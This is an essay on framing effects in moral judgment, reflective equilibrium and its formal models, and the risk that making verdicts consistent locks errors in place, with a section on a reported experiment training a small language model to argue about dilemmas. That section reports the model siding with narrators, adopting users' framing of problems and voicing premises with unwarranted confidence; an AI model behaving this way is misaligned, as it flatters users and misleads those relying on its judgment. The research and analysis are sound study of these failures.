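These shifts are smaller than those framing can produce in verdicts. In the same 2015 study, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble in a disease-type problem when the text mentioned deaths, compared with 32% when it mentioned people saved. Framing seems to affect principles less than verdicts, as the argument requires, but it does affect them.

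That still doesn't establish the conclusion. The fourth premise measures how trustworthy a judgment is by how exposed it is to irrelevant influences, but a false principle can be stable, just as a slaveholder's mistaken verdicts can be.

### Judgments about what counts

Supporters of principles can look for weaker, more secure ones. W. D. Ross doubted that we ever know for certain what we ought to do in a particular case, but thought it self-evident that some facts count for or against an act. For example, breaking a promise counts against an act even when something else outweighs the promise. Stratton-Lake, who defends this view, suggested that framing would not affect such judgments, though he added that this would need testing.

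*Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* (Andow 2017) reports six online experiments with between 98 and 320 participants each. Andow asked people how far they agreed that the death of one person counts against an act, or that saving five counts in its favor.

In a version of the disease problem, 66% preferred the sure program under the "saved" wording and 20% under the "die" wording. Participants also rated four statements about what counted for or against each program, and the wording significantly affected their ratings of only one. When the text said that 400 people would "die" under the sure program, 92% agreed that this counted against it, compared with 74% when the text said that the 400 would "not be saved".

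The order of the trolley cases had a less consistent effect. In his last experiment, whose wording he considered the least ambiguous, Andow asked whether saving five people was "at least one moral reason" in favor of pushing the button that diverts the train. Of the people who saw this case first, 93% agreed, compared with 75% of those who had just read about a man being pushed off a bridge. Andow concluded that framing effects on such judgments are minor and that it is now up to critics to show otherwise. That conclusion seems too strong given the 18-point gap in his clearest experiment.

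Andow also found more disagreement than Ross's followers would expect. Depending on the experiment and the statement, between 6% and 40% of people did not agree that a death counts against an act or that a rescue counts in its favor. About one person in five accepted such a statement for one trolley case and rejected it for another, although the same numbers of people lived and died in both.

Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that many participants had misread the question. Someone who thinks the agent should not push the man may refuse to agree that the rescue "counts in favour" of pushing him, because agreeing sounds like approval. Dabbagh therefore repeated two experiments with 427 and 399 people and gave some of them a longer version. This version first asked what the agent should do, so that participants could give their overall verdict. It then asked whether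 each effect was a positive or negative aspect of the act that counted for or against it "on its own".

Agreement rose from 70% to 90% in the first experiment and from 66% to 87% in the second. Only about 90% of the participants correctly answered a simple question about the relative heights of three people, so inattention may explain most of the remaining disagreement. The order effect also disappeared. Under the original wording, 91% of people agreed that saving five counted in favor of diverting the train when that case came first, but only 62% agreed when it came after the push. Under the longer wording, the figures were 95% and 93%.

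The improvement may have more than one cause, because Dabbagh changed several things at once. In the new version, people could only agree or disagree, so a shift from strong to weak agreement would not have shown up. Each statement also combined two claims, that an effect was positive or negative and that it counted for or against the act. Dabbagh acknowledged that agreement with the first claim might account for some of the result. He also noted that failing to show that intuitions are unreliable does not show that they are reliable.

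Even if these judgments are perfectly stable, they rarely settle a framing conflict. A person who approves of flipping the switch and a person who condemns it can agree that one death counts against the act and that five rescues count in its favor. They disagree about which consideration is stronger, and the order of the cases affects that judgment. In the disease problem, people can accept that 400 certain deaths count against one program and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths counts against the other, and still not know which to choose. They need a principle that compares the two considerations, and such principles are more controversial.

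### Choosing a principle for the trolley cases

Suppose someone approves of flipping the switch when that case comes first and condemns it when it comes after the push. Three principles apply, each with respectable defenders:

| Principle | Flipping the switch | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| Save as many lives as possible | Right | Right |
| Do not kill one person as a means of saving others | Permissible | Wrong |
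| Do not do anything that will kill an innocent person | Wrong | Wrong |

Utilitarians would accept the first principle in this situation, and supporters of the doctrine of double effect accept something like the second. The third is stricter than most people's views, but Thomson, who helped make the trolley problem famous, reached the same verdict on the switch in 2008, when she argued that a bystander may not turn the train after all.

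The first two principles support approving of the switch, and the third supports condemning it. To pick the second principle over the third, a person has to decide whether it is permissible to cause one death as a side effect of saving several people, which is a general form of the question on which their verdicts conflicted. If they pick a principle right after judging the push, the killing may still be on their mind and make the stricter principle seem more attractive.

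A defender of principles can answer that a principle has to fit many cases besides the one in dispute. The principle of saving as many lives as possible implies that killing the patient in the organ transplant story is right. The strict ban on killing forbids pushing the three people off the track in Wiegmann and Waldmann's rescue case, although participants approved of pushing them. Verdicts about these cases give us a reason to prefer one principle to another without relying on the disputed verdict about the switch.

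A simple model shows how strong that reason can be. Suppose that one of two principles is correct, that a reasoner initially considers them equally likely, and that they imply opposite verdicts on ten other cases. The reasoner's verdict on each case is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. If eight verdicts match the first principle and two match the second, then the odds in favor of the first are

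(0.7/0.3)⁸ × (0.3/0.7)² = (0.7/0.3)⁶ ≈ 161 to 1

Verdicts that are individually shaky can together strongly support a principle, which can then settle a case where the reasoner's own verdicts conflict.

This support, like the support from a majority of framings, depends on the errors being independent. If a single prejudice produced the eight matching verdicts, so that they were either all correct or all wrong, they would count as one verdict against two, and the odds would be 7 to 3 in favor of the second principle.

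Framing also affects judgments about some of the cases philosophers use to test principles. In the "loop" case, the agent diverts the train onto a side track that curves back toward the five people. The train would still kill them if it did not hit a man on the side track and stop. Because the man's body stops the train, his death is a means of saving the five, and the doctrine of double effect condemns the act even though the agent only presses a button. Andow reports that Liao and colleagues found that more people approved of pressing the button when they had just judged the switch than when they had just judged a push. Someone who used the loop to choose a principle for resolving one framing conflict would therefore introduce another. It is safer to start with verdicts that stay the same when the framing changes, such as the condemnation of the push, although a stable verdict can still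 be mistaken.

### Reflective equilibrium

If we can revise principles in light of cases and verdicts about cases in light of principles, neither should automatically take priority. John Rawls took this position, proposing that people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases to each other until they fit. He called the resulting state *reflective equilibrium*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this method is the dominant one in moral and political philosophy.

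In Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, people start from their considered judgments, which they make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. They may leave out judgments they feel hesitant about. They then look for principles that would explain the remaining judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they may revise either one. In the narrow version of the method, people mostly tidy up the judgments they began with. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics.

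The method can resolve a framing conflict. Suppose a woman's verdict on flipping the switch depends on the order of the cases, but under every framing she has tried, she condemns the push and the organ transplant and approves of the rescue. The principle of saving the most lives conflicts with her verdicts on the push and the transplant, and a strict ban on killing conflicts with her verdict on the rescue. The doctrine of double effect fits all three verdicts and permits flipping the switch, so she can keep her approval of flipping it and attribute her condemnation of it to the order of the cases.

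Her brother has the same initial verdicts, but Singer's evolutionary explanation persuades him to give up those on the push and the transplant, and he accepts the principle of saving the most lives. He is now as consistent as his sister, and the method allows both results. They agree about the switch but disagree about whether to push the man. A third sibling could instead give up the verdict on the rescue, accept the strict ban, and condemn the switch. Rawls conceded that even one person might reach different equilibria, depending on the starting judgments and the course of the reflection.

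The method can also go wrong at the start, when it leaves out hesitant judgments. This should remove some unreliable ones, but the framing can affect how confident people feel. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, 40% of the philosophers said they had held a stable opinion about the trolley problem beforehand, and the order effects among them were no smaller. Leaving out hesitant judgments may also remove the wrong ones. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone with far-right convictions who feels some attraction to equality and liberty but has little confidence in it. If that person leaves out the hesitant judgments, the method will have nothing left to correct the confident ones with.

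Defenders of the wide version reply that it can deal with framing effects because the theories people should consider include psychological findings about framing, and someone who learns that the order of cases affects verdicts can compensate for it. But 62% of the philosophers in the 2015 study said they knew about framing effects, and this did not make them less susceptible. Most of them spent only a minute or two on each case, though, which is far less reflection than Rawls had in mind. The harder problem is that people can't compensate for a framing effect unless they know which framing caused the error, and they can't learn that just from knowing that such effects exist.

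The philosopher Norman Daniels proposed another safeguard. He argued that when people support a principle with a wider theory, the theory should not rest on the same judgments that led them to the principle, because it would then add no support. The same reasoning applies to a framing conflict. If the woman had accepted the doctrine of double effect because it explained her approval of the switch, she could not use it to show that the approval was correct. Her reasoning avoids circularity only because she chose the doctrine for its fit with the push, the transplant and the rescue.

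Singer has called wide reflective equilibrium "close to vacuous", since it can absorb any criticism as one more argument to consider. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon largely accepts the charge but thinks it does little damage. He compares the method to a level playing field on which principles and judgments of every kind compete. The method does have some content, because it excludes any view that gives one class of judgments priority in advance. It therefore excludes both a general rule of deferring to principles and a rule that a firm verdict about a case always defeats a principle.

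Matthew Brophy proposed in 2025 that wide reflective equilibrium could serve as a framework for aligning language models with human values. Some developers already train models on written principles. When a model's verdict on a case seems right but conflicts with one of those principles, they can rewrite the principle or train the model to give a different verdict. Reflective equilibrium permits both and has no general rule for choosing between them.

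## How making verdicts consistent can fix an error in place

*Stabilizing* a judge means changing it so that it gives the same verdict under every framing. Developers do this when they rewrite a model's principle or retrain the model, and people do it when they settle their own framing conflicts. Stabilizing can leave a wrong verdict in place while removing the contradiction that showed something was wrong.

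### What happens to a hundred flipped verdicts

Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, each with one right answer, and every verdict flips between two equally common framings. The judge's accuracy is 50%, because one of the two verdicts on each question is right. But anyone who asks each question both ways will find all 100 inconsistencies.

Now suppose that someone applies a rule that keeps the right verdict with probability *q*. Accuracy becomes *q*, and on average 100(1 − *q*) questions have the wrong answer under every framing. Asking both ways no longer reveals anything:

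| | Accuracy | Wrong under every framing | Questions that flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 0 | 100 |
| After, with *q* = 0.5 | 50% | 50 | 0 |
| After, with *q* = 0.8 | 80% | 20 | 0 |

Suppose the verdicts on 100 questions change with the framing, and a rule picks which verdict to keep for each. If the rule is no better than a coin toss, accuracy doesn't improve, and 50 questions now get the wrong verdict however they are worded. If the rule is right 80% of the time, accuracy improves a lot, but the 20 remaining errors are now as consistent as the 80 correct verdicts, so rewording the questions can't reveal them.

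Average accuracy can also rise while verdicts about one group get worse. Suppose the rule is right on all 80 questions about citizens and wrong on all 20 about foreigners. Overall accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, but a foreigner's chance of a correct verdict falls from 50% to zero.

The flips are only useful if somebody follows them up. Suppose the 100 questions belong to a set of 1,000, and the judge is right about the other 900 under both framings. A reviewer who always finds the right answer has time for a limited number of checks. If the flips are still there, or if someone kept a list of the questions that used to flip, the reviewer checks those. Otherwise the reviewer has to pick from the 1,000 at random. With *q* = 0.8, the expected number of wrong answers left is:

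| | No checks | 50 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the flips alone | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Stabilize and keep no list | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Stabilize and keep a list | 20 | 10 | 0 |

If nobody will check anything, stabilizing is clearly better than leaving the flips alone. Once the reviewer can make 63 checks, stabilizing without a list is worse than leaving them alone. Stabilizing with a list is at least as good as the alternatives in every column, so the lasting harm in this example comes from losing the list, not from choosing a verdict.

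### How a settled error spreads

People use settled verdicts to find principles, then use those principles to settle new cases. Suppose the 100 questions cover 20 topics, with five questions each. In each topic, a reasoner compares a true principle with a false one, picks the one that fits most of the five settled verdicts, and applies it to 50 new cases.

If each settled verdict is right with probability 0.8 and the errors are independent, the reasoner finds the true principle in 94% of topics. Applying the principles then corrects more errors than it spreads. In the other 6% of topics, the reasoner adopts the false principle and gets all 50 new cases wrong. If that probability is 0.5 instead of 0.8, this happens in half of the topics.

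Errors do more harm when they are clustered. If the 20 wrong verdicts are the verdicts about foreigners, which make up four whole topics, the reasoner adopts four false principles and gets 200 of the 1,000 new cases wrong, compared with about 58 when the errors are independent.

The false principles will also seem well supported. In each of those four topics, all five settled verdicts fit the false principle. A reasoner who treats the verdicts as independent and 70% reliable will put the odds in the principle's favor at (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. Before stabilization, each question had produced one verdict for each side, so the odds were even. The five verdicts now agree only because of one choice of rule.

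### False consistency

The same thing can happen within a single conversation. In *You're allowed to be inconsistent*, a post on his blog Minding Our Way, Nate Soares imagines someone asking Carol how long a homeless person should spend in prison for stealing $10,000 from a middle-class family. She says five years. She is then asked about an upper-class banker who stole $10 million. Her first impulse is to say something like ten years, but she remembers her previous answer, feels pressure to be consistent, and says life. Soares calls this *false consistency*, which means silencing all but one of several conflicting thoughts in order to be consistent.

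These are two different cases, not two framings of one, but the order of the questions strongly affects the answers. Suppose Carol thinks sentences should be proportional to the amount stolen. The banker stole a thousand times as much, so five years for the homeless person implies 5,000 years for the banker. If she had heard about the banker first and said ten years, the same principle would have given the homeless person less than four days. Both pairs of answers are consistent, and she would have reached each by treating her first answer as fixed.

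Her impulse to say ten years might have been worth examining. It could mean that sentences should rise more slowly than the amount stolen, or that five years was too harsh for the homeless person. It could also come from undue sympathy for bankers. She can't tell which until she asks why ten years seemed right.

Soares wants people to treat inconsistency as a warning and investigate it, mediating between the conflicting views and assuming that each is there for a good reason. If the matter is urgent and they know that their feelings respond poorly to large numbers, he advises them to act on the calculation and return to the unease later. His advice is practical, and he presents no data for it. He considers a conflict resolved when every part of oneself is comfortable with the decision, but that comfort is a weak guide to whether the decision is right.

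### A precise version of reflective equilibrium

In reflective equilibrium, people adjust principles and verdicts until they fit each other. This seems more careful than what Carol did, because no answer is fixed in advance. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns the method into rules that a computer can follow.

Their model has a fixed pool of sentences about a topic, the negation of each sentence, and a list of which sentences imply which others. A reasoner's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. They may conflict indirectly, but they never include both a sentence and its negation. Her *theory* is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. The model scores her commitments and theory on three measures:

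- *Account* measures how well the theory's implications match her commitments. It falls if the theory contradicts a commitment or fails to imply one. It falls by less if the theory implies something on which she has no view.
- *Systematicity* is higher when fewer principles imply more sentences. A theory with a single principle gets the full score.
- *Faithfulness* measures how far she has kept her initial commitments. Dropping or denying one lowers it, but adding new ones does not.

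Each measure equals 1 − *x*², where *x* is a penalty between 0 and 1, so small misfits cost little. The total score is a weighted average:

*Z* = *α*_A × account + *α*_S × systematicity + *α*_F × faithfulness

The three weights add up to 1. The reasoner alternates between two steps. She keeps her commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest total, then keeps the theory fixed and picks the commitments with the highest total. If several options tie, she keeps her current one if it is among them, and otherwise picks one of them at random. She stops at a *fixed point*, where neither step changes anything.

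Beisbart and colleagues prove that she always reaches one. She can leave things as they are at every step and changes her mind only for a strictly better option, so every change raises the total and she can never return to a combination she has left. A finite pool of sentences allows only finitely many combinations, so she must eventually stop.

The proof concerns the score, which does not depend on whether any commitment is true. In one of their examples, the pool contains two rival principles and five verdicts, which we can call *a* to *e*. Principle 1 implies *a*, *b* and *c*, and rules out *d*. Principle 2 implies *c*, *d* and *e*, and rules out *b*. The reasoner starts with Principle 2 and the verdicts *a*, *b* and *c*, which is inconsistent because Principle 2 rules out *b*. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. She ends up with Principle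 1 as her theory, still accepts *a*, *b* and *c*, and now denies both *d* and Principle 2.

The model's formulas give this state a score of 0.998 and the best state based on Principle 2 a score of 0.992. In both states, a single principle fits her commitments perfectly. The scores differ only because adopting Principle 1 means giving up one of her starting views, while keeping Principle 2 would mean giving up two. If Principle 2 was the one true belief that could have corrected the others, she has replaced it with its negation.

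If faithfulness had weighed more than account in this example, the formulas would have made it best for her to keep all four starting views, even though they contain a contradiction. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method, the topic or the reasoner should determine the weights.

In another example, the reasoner starts with all five verdicts and no principle. Each of the two principles fits three of the verdicts and rules out one, so they tie, and the model picks one at random. She ends up either accepting *b* and denying *d* or the reverse. Either way, her commitments match her theory perfectly, and nobody could tell from her final views that the choice was random.

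### How much depends on the starting views

Beisbart and colleagues ran the model from 500 random starting points. In 95% of the runs, the reasoner ended in the best state available from that start. The best state can differ from one start to another, and Freivogel (2023) measured how much in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* He generated 13,000 random sets of implications among seven sentences and paired each with two random sets of starting views. He counted only the strictest equilibria, where the state is the best available and the theory implies all the commitments and nothing else.

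About half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one such equilibrium, and 77% of those led to only one. In 2,444 pairs, both starting points led to exactly one equilibrium, but it was the same one in only 27% of those pairs. The process did bring people closer together in a weaker sense. Two sets of views are compatible if one person could hold both without contradiction, and 7% of the pairs of starting views were compatible, compared with 31% of the pairs of equilibria. But 17% of the pairs that began as compatible ended up incompatible.

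Freivogel also tested the complaint that the method can justify anything. For 30 sets of implications, he ran the model from all 2,186 possible sets of starting views. Typically, about 870 of these led to an equilibrium, and they reached only about 22 different ones, so the method rules out most combinations of beliefs. But in all 30 cases, every sentence appeared in some equilibrium, and so did its negation. Someone determined to defend a particular verdict could therefore always have found starting views that led to it.

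These were abstract sentences with random implications, and people who argue about ethics usually have more in common than that. But agreement may be hard to reach in other models too. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) found it surprisingly difficult for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria, even when every member was certain to reach one. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe another model by the same two researchers, in which people set precedents for one another. The more they communicated, the more likely they were to adopt the same principle. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who follow each other's precedents will also share each other's mistakes.

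### Conservatism and lock-in

In 1985, the philosopher Richard Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium seems only to reshuffle a person's initial prejudices. Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, tested the complaint by comparing a model of reflective equilibrium with two deliberately conservative procedures in 11,250 set-ups. One looks for the smallest set of principles behind the starting views and accepts exactly what those principles imply. The other keeps the starting views if they are consistent and otherwise drops one at random. He compared how far each procedure moved from the starting views, how often it preserved inconsistencies, and how simple the resulting views were.

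The model clearly did better only under some weights, generally those that favored account and systematicity. So the method need not be conservative, but the worry about prejudice remains, because a procedure that moves people further from their starting views may also move them further from the truth.

Ignoring the starting views altogether creates the opposite problem. Freivogel (2023) proves in *Virtuously Circular* that if faithfulness to them has no weight, the best states are those that combine a single consistent principle with everything it implies. A pool of seven sentences and their negations contains seven to fourteen such principles, all with a perfect score. The reasoner is then free of her prejudices, but the score gives her no reason to choose one of these principles over another.

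Freivogel also proves that a state with a perfect total of 1 is the best available under every choice of weights. The reasoner who gave up Principle 2 scores 0.998 instead of 1 only because the model still compares her state with her original views. If she forgets those views and begins a new round of reflection from her current commitments, faithfulness also equals 1, and no change in the weights will give her a reason to revise anything.

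This is a simple case of *lock-in*, in which a mistaken verdict has become hard to notice or reverse. She needs something new, such as an implication she had overlooked or a person who disagrees with her, because more reflection of the same kind will not help. Lock-in is also more likely if other people have built on her verdict, because reversing it then means revising their conclusions too.

### Training a language model to be consistent

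An experiment at Google DeepMind made a language model more consistent without improving its moral judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about moral dilemmas, on the theory that a model that argues better will also judge better.

They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to check that in each one a person could fulfill either of two duties but not both. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight answers from the perspective of one of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism. It then compared the answers in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and chose the better argued. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training reinforced the answers that won most often. The researchers then tested the model on questions that it had not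 seen in training:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party is narrating | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral of a fable from five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first row covers flips in 680 ambiguous scenarios. The second row measures what the researchers call moral sycophancy, which is also a framing effect. Training halved the effect of option order but left moral sycophancy, a much larger effect, almost unchanged. A developer who tested only option order would have thought the model much more reliable than it was.

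The trained model's replies also sounded more confident. The share that gave indirect advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%, and words such as "must" and "should" became much more common. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that a model like this would put whatever premises a user brings into confident language, and that consistency checks would hide the risk.

Putting four chosen examples into the original model's prompt, without any training, produced an even sharper contrast. Flips fell to 2.1%, and siding with the narrator fell to 26.8%, so the examples improved the model in one respect where training had not. But the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts, and it declared 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios impossible to resolve, up from 5.

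The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to take its premises from the prompt because that requires the least effort, but they did not test this explanation. They trained one small model, once for each version of the training, so chance differences between runs could explain part of the results. However, two variations on the training produced the same general pattern. The original and trained models each scored their own acceptance of the user's framing. When a larger model scored the same replies, acceptance also rose, by 4.3 points, but its scores often differed from the models' own scores on particular posts. The fable test accepts only one moral for each fable, so a lower score may not always mean worse judgment.

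The experiment shows that a model can become much more consistent while its performance on other tests stays the same or declines. It does not show that becoming consistent made the model worse, because training rewarded good arguments rather than consistent verdicts.

### The case for stabilizing

An unstable judge can be exploited, because whoever picks the framing picks the verdict. Suppose landlords bring the judge the 100 questions from the first example, each about a dispute with a tenant, and the landlord is in the right in half of them. Landlords who know which wording helps them will win all 100. If someone stabilizes the judge by tossing a coin to settle each question, whatever its wording, accuracy stays at about 50%, but the landlords lose their advantage. Stabilizing a judge can therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't make any verdict more likely to be right.

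With consistent verdicts, people in the same situation also get the same answer. If a hospital's treatment policy depends on whether a doctor writes "survival" or "mortality", two patients with the same illness may receive different care for no reason that either could accept.

A stable error can also be easier to prove. When an unstable judge gives a wrong verdict, its defenders can blame an unlucky wording and suggest asking again. A critic can show anyone an error that appears every time, and a single correction will fix it for everyone. But the critic first has to suspect that the verdict is wrong, and making verdicts consistent removes one of the main reasons to suspect it.

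Making verdicts consistent moves control from the people who word the questions to the people who choose the rule. That is an improvement if the people asking have a stake in the answer and the people choosing the rule do not. It is much less attractive if those choosing the rule share a prejudice, since their mistake will then affect everyone who asks. The argument for consistency is also weak when nobody will act on the verdicts. A researcher who asks every question in several wordings can't be manipulated by any one of them, and the changes in verdict show where more thought is needed.

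### Keeping the losing verdict

The reviewer example suggests a safeguard, which is to make the judge consistent but keep a list of the questions on which its verdict used to change with the framing. For each question, the list should include the rejected verdict, the framings that produced it, and the reason for rejecting it.

It helps to record the reason for a verdict because the reason may later turn out to be false. Suppose a hospital adopts a new treatment with a 50% survival rate because it believes the old one saved only 40% of patients. It dismisses the opposite verdict, which doctors reached after reading that half of the patients would die. If the old treatment turns out to have saved 60%, a hospital that recorded its reason will know to reconsider, while one that recorded only its decision will have to rely on someone happening to notice the connection.

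A record also guards against the kind of lock-in that arises in the formal model. The reasoner who abandoned Principle 2 gets a perfect score only if she treats her revised views as the starting point. As long as she compares her current views with her original ones, she can see what she gave up for consistency and test whether the same views would win under other weights. Soares would add that the losing view should be considered before the decision as well as recorded. Carol, for example, could have recorded "ten years" without asking herself where the number came from.

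### Deciding when to reopen a verdict

Whoever settles a conflict should also record what would reopen it, since a record is of little use if nobody consults it. Brun and colleagues describe an example from the philosopher Manuel Cordes. The double jeopardy principle in British law barred courts from reexamining a case. Once DNA testing existed, the principle clashed with people's convictions about what should happen, and Britain gave it up, though no moral argument had refuted it. New facts about what evidence could show had changed the principle's implications, and people were still willing to judge it by those implications.

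Disagreement can also prompt people to re-examine their judgments. Freivogel, drawing on the philosophers T. M. Scanlon and Folke Tersman, argues that people who reach very different equilibria should doubt whether all of them really are in equilibrium, and look again. Brun and colleagues report that Tersman goes further and thinks people should not use a verdict as a starting point at all if others who are equally well placed to judge the question disagree with it. This rule would keep some prejudices out, but Tersman admits that having fewer starting points leaves more choices open. The rule also can't exclude a prejudice shared by everyone whose opinion counts.

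If any new wording that flips a verdict is enough to reopen it, people who want a different answer can keep rewording the question, and stabilizing the verdict has achieved nothing. A reasonable compromise is to let a new fact or argument reopen the verdict, and to record a flip under a new wording without changing the verdict. Several flips in the same direction might justify a review. It also makes sense to set the conditions for reopening before anyone knows which verdict will win, since the winners have an interest in making them strict.

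### Correction from outside

Something other than the judge must also check the judge's verdicts. In the DeepMind experiment, the same model wrote and judged the arguments, so training changed both its writing and its judging. The researchers tested its judging on pairs of arguments written by people. Its preference changed with the order of the arguments in 29.9% of pairs before training and 38.5% afterwards. Its moral verdicts had become more consistent, but it compared arguments less consistently.

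De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found the trained model's weaknesses by testing it on material not used in training. Any attempt to make verdicts consistent can be tested the same way. Some framings should be held back, because a judge who has only learned to answer the others alike will still change verdicts on these. A consistent judge can still be wrong, so the judge should also be checked on cases with an agreed answer, and the researchers recommend measuring consistency and validity separately.

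The outside reviewers must also be free to disagree. If an organization grades its reviewers by how often they agree with the judge, it will gradually replace those who notice errors with those who don't. A second language model may not be independent enough to serve as a reviewer either, particularly if it comes from the same developer and makes the same mistakes.

The people affected by the verdicts often know things that reviewers do not. In the earlier example, a reviewer who checks 50 of the 1,000 questions at random will find on average one of the 20 errors. The foreigners who received those 20 verdicts have good reason to suspect that something is wrong, and if they can appeal, the reviewer knows where to look. Some people will appeal correct verdicts too, but even if everyone involved in the 100 questions appealed, the reviewer would have a tenth as many cases to search. An appeal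 works only if the reviewer can change the rule as well as overturn the verdict, because otherwise the next foreigner will receive the same wrong answer.
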